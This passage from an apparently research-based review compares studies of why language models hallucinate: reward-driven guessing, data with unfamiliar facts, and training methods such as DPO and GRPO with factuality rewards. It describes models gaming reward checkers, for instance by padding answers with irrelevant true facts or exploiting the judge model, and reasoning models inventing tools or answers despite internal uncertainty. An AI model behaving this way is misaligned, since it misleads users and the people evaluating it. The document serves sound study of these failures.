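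Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The results fit both reward hacking and ordinary compliance, the one prediction that might have favoured the reward explanation failed, and no run changed the reward. That verdict seems right, and if anything generous to the reward explanation, given the early rise during supervised fine-tuning. The absolute rates also call for caution, because about a fifth of the citations that the judging model marked as fabricated were real according to hand labels, all of which Naboulsi supplied alone.

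### Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, came closer to testing a reward directly, because they trained the models themselves. They ran reinforcement learning with binary grading on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but the grading never rewarded that reply.

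They then tested the models on questions without an answer. UMWP contains word problems that people have made unsolvable, and SelfAware contains questions nobody knows the answer to, such as where all aliens are located. After training, every model abstained less often on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, abstained on 30% of the unsolvable word problems before training and 8% after.

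This resembles the experiment that the previous section called for, and it is the best evidence here that binary grading can make a model give false answers where it previously gave none. But it lacks a control model trained on the same problems with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the model answers. Every problem in the training set had a solution, so the model might have learned that problems always have one, whatever the reward.

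Shi and colleagues also trained copies of the models on data in which a language model had rewritten 10% of the problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The table compares the percentages after standard training and after this mixed training.

| Model | Abstains on unsolvable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on MATH-500 |
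|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed on the word problems when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and learned to abstain only when 30% were. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, but fell by ten on one small competition set. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from 36% to 25%.

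Since abstention recovers so readily, at least the larger models must have kept the ability to abstain through standard training. They could detect a missing number but did not act on it until they were rewarded for doing so. However, the mixed training changes both the questions the model is trained on and the behaviour that is rewarded at the same time.

The jump on factual questions is more surprising, because the training included no factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but their data do not establish this. They used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%, and they report no abstention rate on answerable factual questions. The mathematics scores show that the models did not decline every question, but they could still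 have become far too cautious about factual ones.

A question that nobody can answer also differs from one that a particular model cannot answer. The wording of a question about the location of all aliens is enough to identify it as unanswerable. But a request for Adam Kalai's birthday looks the same as a request for a birthday the model has memorised, so to abstain in the right cases the model has to distinguish facts it has memorised from facts it has not. An experiment with unanswerable questions can therefore show that a reward suppresses abstention without showing how a model would handle gaps in its own memory.

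### The same stages, measured by abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises, ask about events after training, or lack essential information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, and pointing out the missing weight counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

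They ran the benchmark on the Tülu 3 checkpoints, two of the three model families that Naboulsi used, and found nearly the reverse pattern. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO tended to increase abstention on most kinds of question, but fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of them. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the stage that made no difference to fabricated citations.

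The two findings are compatible because the studies count different things. A base model that rambles in reply to a question neither abstains nor cites, so it does badly on AbstentionBench and well in Naboulsi's data. Fine-tuning teaches it to do both in recognisable form, so it can say that a question has a false premise, but it can also produce a properly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist. Even within one family of models, whether post-training increases hallucination therefore depends on what a study counts. The last stage of post-training matters most for the reward explanation because it introduces binary grading. Kirichenko and colleagues find that models abstain less after this stage, as the explanation predicts, although the training covered mathematics and instruction following and most of the questions did not.

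Kirichenko and colleagues found a larger drop in abstention in two *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, based on Qwen2.5 32B, with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where their accuracy had improved. Raising s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) increased its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level or fell.

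The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave definite answers, and they frequently made up the missing information to finish the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap between what reasoning models register internally about whether a problem is solvable and what they reply. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a reward that favours definite answers. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the DeepSeek model learned its reasoning by *distillation*, training on the output of a stronger model. That stronger model had gone through reinforcement learning, so any effect of its reward reached the smaller one by imitation.

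These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A prompt describing when to abstain was enough to raise abstention in both the ordinary and the reasoning models, without making them abstain much more often when they should have answered.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a reasoning step

A reasoning model usually differs from its ordinary counterpart in both its reasoning and the training that produced it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. They studied *tool hallucination*, in which a model calls a program that doesn't exist or uses one that has nothing to do with the request. For example, if asked for the current time, a model with no clock might make up a time function and report its supposed output.

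Yin and colleagues' benchmark has queries for 296 tools, and each query is impossible to answer without its tool. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, using the same training data, reward function and settings. One copy had to think before acting, while the other had to act directly.

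| Model | Hallucination rate, no tool available | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool available | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

When no tool was available, training without a reasoning step raised the hallucination rate by about 7 points, while training with one raised it by 55. Both copies had the same reward function, so the reward alone cannot account for the difference. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning itself.

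The two runs differ in more than whether the model reasoned. The copy that reasoned also learned far more of the task, with its score doubling from 0.22 to 0.45 while the other reached only 0.28. Reasoning itself may lead the model to invent tools. It may also help the model learn more from a reward that favours tool use, which in turn makes the model more likely to try to use tools that don't exist. Comparing the two copies at equal scores would help decide between these explanations.

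Some of the paper's other results favour the second reading. The Qwen3 models can run with or without thinking on the same weights. With no tool available, switching thinking on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, or about four more queries out of 296, and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter model. With an irrelevant tool, it raised the smaller model's rate by 21 points and the larger model's by 4. Thinking increased hallucination in all four comparisons, but by far less than 55 points. The large jump seems to require both the reasoning and the training that rewards its results.

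A general decline in following instructions does not explain the rise in tool hallucination either, since the trained model's score on one test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. GRPO on school mathematics problems also raised tool hallucination, so the training did not have to involve tools.

Inventing a tool and misremembering a birthday are different failures, and reasoning may affect them differently. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored. But when no answer exists, a longer chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to make one up.

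### Two released models with similar accuracy

Comparisons between commercial models have realistic scale but almost no experimental control. One example is the SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues use to illustrate how guessing adds errors. As the table in the first section showed, OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had nearly equal shares of correct answers (24% and 22%) but very different shares of wrong ones (75% and 26%). Among the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 99% of the time, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

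The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gets more questions right than o4-mini would if it withheld answers at random. If o4-mini did this until it answered equally few questions, it would get about 12% right, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If the two models knew exactly the same facts, only two of the 51 additional answers that o4-mini gives per 100 questions would be correct, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would have chosen its abstentions almost perfectly. But the newer model may know more and decline some questions that it could have got right, which could also produce similar accuracy.

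Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to strategic guessing, which fits the numbers. In describing the comparison, however, they do not say what OpenAI changed between the two models, which could include the pretraining data, size, reasoning training and instructions as well as the reward. Any of these might raise abstention, and a model that better predicts which of its answers are correct would abstain more usefully under the same reward. The figures rule out one simple form of the capacity explanation, in which a model that can answer few questions correctly must answer the rest wrongly. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered about 22% of the questions correctly and avoided a false answer on two thirds of the rest.

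## Preference optimisation on verified claims

In the experiments below, researchers rank responses by how many of their claims are true, then train the model with DPO to favour the more truthful ones. Unlike a comparison of two released models, these experiments test a specific change to which of two responses counts as better.

Most of these experiments use biographies or medical answers, where a single response mixes true and false claims. A model can therefore state fewer falsehoods by leaving claims out, without saying "I don't know". If it makes more true claims about people who were not in the preference data, it is using more of what it had already stored, because rankings of other people's biographies contain no facts about them. If false claims fall by a larger proportion than true ones, the model has become better at selecting what to leave out. If both fall by the same proportion,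 its answers have only become shorter.

### Ranking a model's own responses

The earliest of these experiments, from 2023, is the one by Tian and colleagues. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from Llama-1-7B, an open model from Meta. For medicine, sample six answers to each of six questions about 150 conditions.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
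3. Score each claim for truthfulness, and average the scores over the response.
4. Pair up the responses to each prompt and mark the one with the higher average as preferred. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
5. Fine-tune the model on all the sampled responses, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

The pairs stay fixed during training, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps scoring new responses from the changing model.

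Tian and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a claim. One uses FactScore, a program that checks the claim against its subject's Wikipedia article. The other uses only the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If 15 of the 20 answers give 1951 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year, a claim that he was born in 1951 scores 0.75. A claim that he was born in 1955 would also score 0.75, because the method never compares the claim with the most common answer. The method therefore favours claims about subjects on which the model answers consistently.

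The confidence method uses no outside facts, since GPT-3.5 writes the questions but doesn't answer them. If the method works, the model must already have contained usable information about which of its claims were reliable. This inference is strongest for Llama-1, because Tian and colleagues used Llama-1's confidence scores even when they trained Llama-2.

### Claim counts under the two scorers

The table shows the average number of true and false claims per response, counted with FactScore, for people and conditions that were not in the training data.

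| Model and training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medicine: true | Medicine: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| with Wikipedia ranking | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| with confidence ranking | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| with Wikipedia ranking | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| with confidence ranking | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

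With the Wikipedia ranking, Llama-1's biographies lost about eight false claims and gained one true one, so most of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Llama-2 gained almost five true claims, which must have been in its weights or easy to guess. But the sampled responses came from Llama-1, so the fine-tuned Llama-2 had learned to imitate a weaker model, and some of the gain may just be recovery from that training.

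The confidence ranking made Llama-1's biographies more selective, with 77% as many true claims as before but only 24% as many false ones. Random omission would have cut both by the same proportion, so this is good evidence of some self-knowledge. After training, the model applied it to new people without having to answer each question 20 times. In medicine, the same ranking hardly helped Llama-1. True and false claims both rose a little, and the share of true ones went from 63% to 64%.

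Ordinary RLHF had apparently left some of this information unused. Llama-2-Chat, which had already gone through RLHF, averaged 19.0 true and 6.4 false claims per biography. Further training with the confidence ranking raised the true claims to 20.9 and reduced the false ones to 4.8.

FactScore produced both the Wikipedia rankings used in training and the final counts, so the model might have learned to exploit FactScore's weaknesses. Tian and colleagues therefore asked people to check Llama-1's responses against Wikipedia. By the human count, training on the Wikipedia rankings raised the share of correct facts from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medicine. The trained models wrote simpler, more direct sentences, but neither FactScore nor the human check measures how informative a claim is, so saying that someone was a writer counts as much as giving the exact date of her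 first novel.

### The model as its own fact-checker

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, asked the model directly whether each of its claims was true. A claim's score is the probability the model gives to the answer "true", so this method does assess the claim itself. They also tried first tuning the model's judgement on questions with known answers, using about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The table shows claims per biography.

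| Ranking used in training | Llama-1-7B: true | Llama-1-7B: false | Llama-2-7B: true | Llama-2-7B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7 | 16.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Confidence method, repeated | 11.0 | 21.3 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| Model's own judgement | 6.2 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Judgement tuned on known answers | 8.5 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 14.4 |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the confidence method, the models made more true claims and more false ones, and Llama-1's share of true claims stayed at 31%. They suggest that their result may differ from the original because they used far fewer training prompts. Using Llama-1's untuned judgement cut both its true and false claims by about a fifth, so the model said less without becoming more selective.

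Llama-1 made more true claims and fewer false ones only when trained with the tuned judge. Because that judge had learned from known answers, this result is weaker evidence of what the model could tell unaided. The untuned judge's accuracy also varied a lot by subject. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-2 rated a right answer above a random wrong one 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it did so 51% of the time, which is about chance, so its own judgement could not reliably correct misconceptions it shared.

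### More accurate training text, less accurate model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on more accurate text from elsewhere worked less well than ranking the model's own text. They gave Llama-2-7B a search tool, which made its biographies considerably more accurate, and then used those biographies to train the same model to write without the tool. The training data covered 500 people, and the test covered 183.

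| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39% |
| None, but with search | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with search | 13.5 | 23.7 | 36% |
| DPO, its own better biographies preferred to its worse ones | 15.4 | 20.7 | 42% |
| DPO, biographies written with search preferred to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 24% |

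The result in the last row is surprising because the preferred biographies were more accurate on average. But they were also full of details the model had not learned. The model apparently learned to supply such details, which it had to make up without search. Training a model to prefer more accurate text can therefore increase hallucination if the model cannot detect what made the text accurate.

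This result suggests that the content of the training data is a third possible cause of hallucination, besides rewards and capacity limits. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause errors even though it involves no reward, and even if the model has enough capacity to store the facts.

### What unfamiliar facts do to familiar ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspected cause directly on short factual questions. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as happened when they asked where Benedict is located (Hubbard County). They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

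The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, since the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a linear fit:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

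Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer. For a model that has learned the whole set, the fit predicts 44.2% accuracy if every fact was known and 36.4% if half were unknown. When training stopped early, a copy trained only on unknown facts could still answer 96% of the questions that the original model had always got right. After 50 passes, it could answer only 56% of them.

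Training worked best on facts that the model recalled with some prompts but not others, giving 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always recalled. Most of the difference came from test questions whose answers the model also recalled only sometimes. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce recall failures or create new ones, depending on which facts it uses.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why the damage occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at 96%. They considered three explanations: the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, new facts displace old ones because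 the model's capacity is limited, or new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To test whether the forgetting came from a habit of answering, limited capacity or interference, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places with name-like labels, such as "Bergadena", and places with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". A habit of answering or limited capacity should cause the same amount of forgetting in both cases. But facts about the name-like places caused more forgetting as the number of places grew, while facts about the coded places caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The researchers conclude that interference is a main cause.

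Their remedy, *self-distillation*, supports this. It penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, much like the KL penalty. This reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones, so the weights evidently had room for both. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where facts appear only incidentally, self-distillation reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

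Interference is a less convincing explanation of Lin and colleagues' results. If fine-tuning on the biographies written with search had made the model forget, it should have made fewer true claims than the copy trained on its own text. It made about as many (13.5 against 13.4), but its false claims rose by two. This looks more like a habit of supplying details than forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues' test could easily miss such a habit, because it used questions that the model had been answering correctly, where a greater readiness to guess would not reduce its accuracy.

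Other work gives some support to both mechanisms. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training data answered such questions, which is consistent with a learned habit. Sun and colleagues found that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts, which is closer to interference. Such a habit could also explain why Naboulsi found the steepest rise in invented citations during supervised fine-tuning, if the model did not know the works cited in its training examples.

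### Preferences for helpfulness and for factuality

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 answers to general instructions, all written by people, and applied DPO with preferences for following instructions, for factuality, or for both. To measure helpfulness, they had a GPT-4 model compare responses to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model beats the one trained to follow instructions, so that model's own rate is 50% by definition. The claims are from biographies.

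| Training of Llama-2-70B | Win rate | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with sample biographies in the prompt | not measured | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on people's answers | 27% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 45% |
| … then DPO for following instructions | 50% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42% |
| … then DPO for factuality | 41% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47% |
| … then DPO for both | 52% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45% |
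| FLAME | 51% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48% |

The preference for following instructions added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. Only 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims the model made before. A reward that favours longer, more detailed responses seems to make the model add facts it has learned less well. The preference for factuality removed about three false claims and one true one, and the win rate improved less. The two preferences don't always conflict, though. On AlpacaEval's factual instructions, DPO for following instructions raised the share of true claims from 39% to 42%.

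The full FLAME recipe combines both preferences and also changes the fine-tuning data. For instructions that call for facts, the model learns from responses it generated itself before fine-tuning. For other instructions, it learns from answers written by people. FLAME's biographies had 1.3 more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones than those from the ordinary pipeline in the third row, and its win rate was about the same. For Marianne McAndrew, who is little known, the ordinary pipeline wrote a detailed and largely wrong response, while FLAME wrote a shorter one.

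These results suggest that a preference for detailed answers can cause hallucination even without binary grading. But even FLAME has a lower share of true claims than the pretrained model, and most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, so the data contributed as well as the rewards.

### Rewarding sentences instead of whole responses

DPO makes the whole preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, including any falsehoods in it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, restrict the loss to the sentences that deserve reward or punishment:

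$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{true}(y_w)} \log \rho(s_i) \;-\! \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false}(y_l)} \log \rho(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(s_i)$ is the ratio from the DPO loss, computed for a single sentence $s_i$ given the text before it. The sums cover only the true sentences of the preferred response $y_w$ and the false sentences of the rejected response $y_l$. If the preferred response has four true sentences and one false, and the rejected one has two true and three false, ordinary DPO uses all ten sentences while Mask-DPO uses seven.

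Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. A separate model, ANAH-v2, judged which sentences were true. The table gives the total number of sentences across 177 questions about new topics, as judged by ANAH-v2, and the average number of claims per biography, as judged by FactScore.

| Training | New topics: true sentences | New topics: false sentences | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims |
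|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Tian's method with FactScore | 657 | 499 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

Ordinary DPO with the same judge gave 447 true and 206 false sentences on the new topics. Masking therefore improved both counts, which suggests that ordinary DPO suppressed true sentences because they appeared in rejected responses.

However, ANAH-v2 also supplied the training signal. Measured by ANAH-v2, the share of true sentences rose by 28 points, from 49% to 78%. Measured by FactScore on the same questions, the share of true claims rose by only 6 points, from 19% to 26%. True claims per response did not increase (5.95 before, 5.90 after), while false ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6. Gu and colleagues take the rise on both measures as a sign that the model did not seriously exploit its judge. But the FactScore gain was so much smaller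 that much of the 28-point gain may be specific to ANAH-v2.

The gains carried over to biographies, which were not in the training data, but through selective omission: true claims fell by 28% and false ones by 52%. Training on a wider variety of topics also helped. When trained on a third of the questions, the model reached 69% on the new topics if those questions covered all the training topics, and 65% if they covered only a third of them.

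Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's knowledge and not just how often it states what it knows. They sampled many responses to each question and kept the most accurate. They reason that if training had only made good responses more frequent, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of samples grows.

| Responses sampled | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
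| Original model | 47.8% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| After Mask-DPO | 70.7% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |

The original model partly catches up, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 13. Its best response out of 16 is also more accurate than a typical response from the trained model, so it could already produce responses of that quality. Because the score is the share of sentences that are true, a model that leaves out doubtful sentences can keep its lead at any number of samples. The result therefore fits better selection at least as well as it fits new knowledge.

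Gu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with preferred responses that the same model wrote with a reference document in its prompt. After this training, the model wrote 877 true sentences and 1,347 false ones. Its output more than doubled and became less accurate than before training, much as in the pilot study by Lin and colleagues.

### Correcting the preference labels

Many preference datasets contain pairs in which the preferred response is false and the rejected one is true. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the preference in such pairs. They also added invented falsehoods as rejected responses, for a total of 45,000 pairs. Their method, F-DPO, then changes the loss:

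$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big)\big], \qquad m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

The term $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is usually 100. Ordinary DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta m)$. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, such as $m = 50$ with $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is only 0.007. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\Delta h = 1$, the factor becomes $\sigma(5)$, or 0.993, so training keeps pushing the true and false responses apart.

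The table shows hallucination rates for five of the seven models, measured as the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO, original labels | DPO, corrected labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
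| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The two middle columns approximate the experiment described earlier, in which only the reward changes. DPO with the original labels raised the hallucination rate in four of these models, and correcting the labels removed nearly all of the increase. This is direct evidence that preferences for false answers can create errors, and that the errors don't come from DPO itself. It is weaker evidence on whether grading discourages abstention, because the corrected pairs favour true responses, not "I don't know".

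The benefits of the full method are less certain. The smaller Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. On new questions from AlpacaEval, the rate fell in four of the seven models and rose in three, mostly by less than one percentage point. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 58.5% of the time, up from 50%. Shorter answers can't explain this gain because the questions are multiple choice, but such questions test whether a model can recognise a true answer, which is easier than recalling one.

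GPT-4o-mini also both labelled the training data and graded the results. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its grades and people's, but their examples show that it sometimes graded something other than truth. It gave a factuality score of 1 to a response that agreed to help break an agency's encryption, on the grounds that this was illegal and unethical, and 9 to a response that declined. Some of the measured drop in hallucination may therefore come from models refusing harmful requests. The study does not count true and false claims, so it cannot show whether the models recalled more facts or left more out.

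## Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

DPO's preference pairs are fixed, so they go out of date as the model changes. The model may stop writing responses like those in the pairs and start making errors that no pair contains. In *online* reinforcement learning, here with GRPO, a checker scores the model's new responses throughout training. This penalizes new kinds of error as soon as they appear, but it also rewards new ways of fooling the checker just as quickly.

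The checker also has to be fast enough to use during training. The program VeriScore extracts the claims from a response, searches the web for evidence and uses a language model to judge each claim. This originally took about two minutes per response. In a study that first appeared in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

### How a model can game a reward for precision

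*Precision* is the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. A response with one true claim can score as well as one with fifty and is much easier to write, so a reward for precision alone encourages short answers. Adding credit for each true claim encourages the model to include irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

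Their reward combines precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer $y$ above $y_{\text{ref}}$, an answer from the model before training. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

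The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also affects what the model learns. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it makes the first term grow with the number of claims when precision stays the same. A response with one true claim and no false ones earns 0.5, while one with fifty true claims and no false ones earns 0.98. Leaving out the false claims in a response with 15 true and 5 false raises the term from 0.71 to 0.94.

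A response with no claims earns 0 from the first two terms, the same as a response in which every claim is false. Apart from the relevance term, this reward therefore resembles binary grading in that abstaining completely never earns more than guessing. It trains a model to leave doubtful details out of a long answer, but not to abstain when it has no information about a person.

### More true claims and fewer false ones

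Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most precise answers to 3,000 synthetic questions, then applied either DPO or GRPO using about 4,000 other questions. The table shows averages over six test sets that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's response to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
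|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% by definition |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0% |
| … then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| … then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| … for precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| … for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| … for all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
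| … for all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, fine-tuning removed a quarter of the true claims. DPO restored them, perhaps because the researchers had paired responses of similar length, but made the answers less helpful. Their main model, trained using GRPO with rewards for precision and relevance, made half as many false claims and 23% more true ones.

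The reward for precision alone did not lead to short answers in this comparison, probably because of the 1 in its denominator. The model instead increased its reward by stating facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding credit for detail further improved precision and the number of true claims, but made the answers worse because the model filled them with general statements. Precision and the number of true claims can therefore both rise while answers become less useful, and only the win rate shows this decline.

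Some of the claims the main model added after training were specific. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left this out and added the hospital's street address. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had probably already stored such details. The reward therefore seems to have improved recall as well as the selection of claims.

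### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response and eight passages from web pages that the researchers had stored in advance. The researchers instructed it not to count omitted information as an error, so "I don't know" earns 1, which it never does under binary grading for correctness. A claim that the documents neither support nor contradict also passes.

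They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on factual questions from real conversations with chatbots, and compared several rewards. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false. For PopQA and for GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

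| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long answers: false | PopQA: wrong | GPQA: wrong | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO for general quality | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO for VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

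The three GRPO runs differ in little besides the reward. Training on a language model's rating of general quality made long answers slightly less accurate, so further training alone does not explain the improvement under the other two rewards. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this rating by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale.

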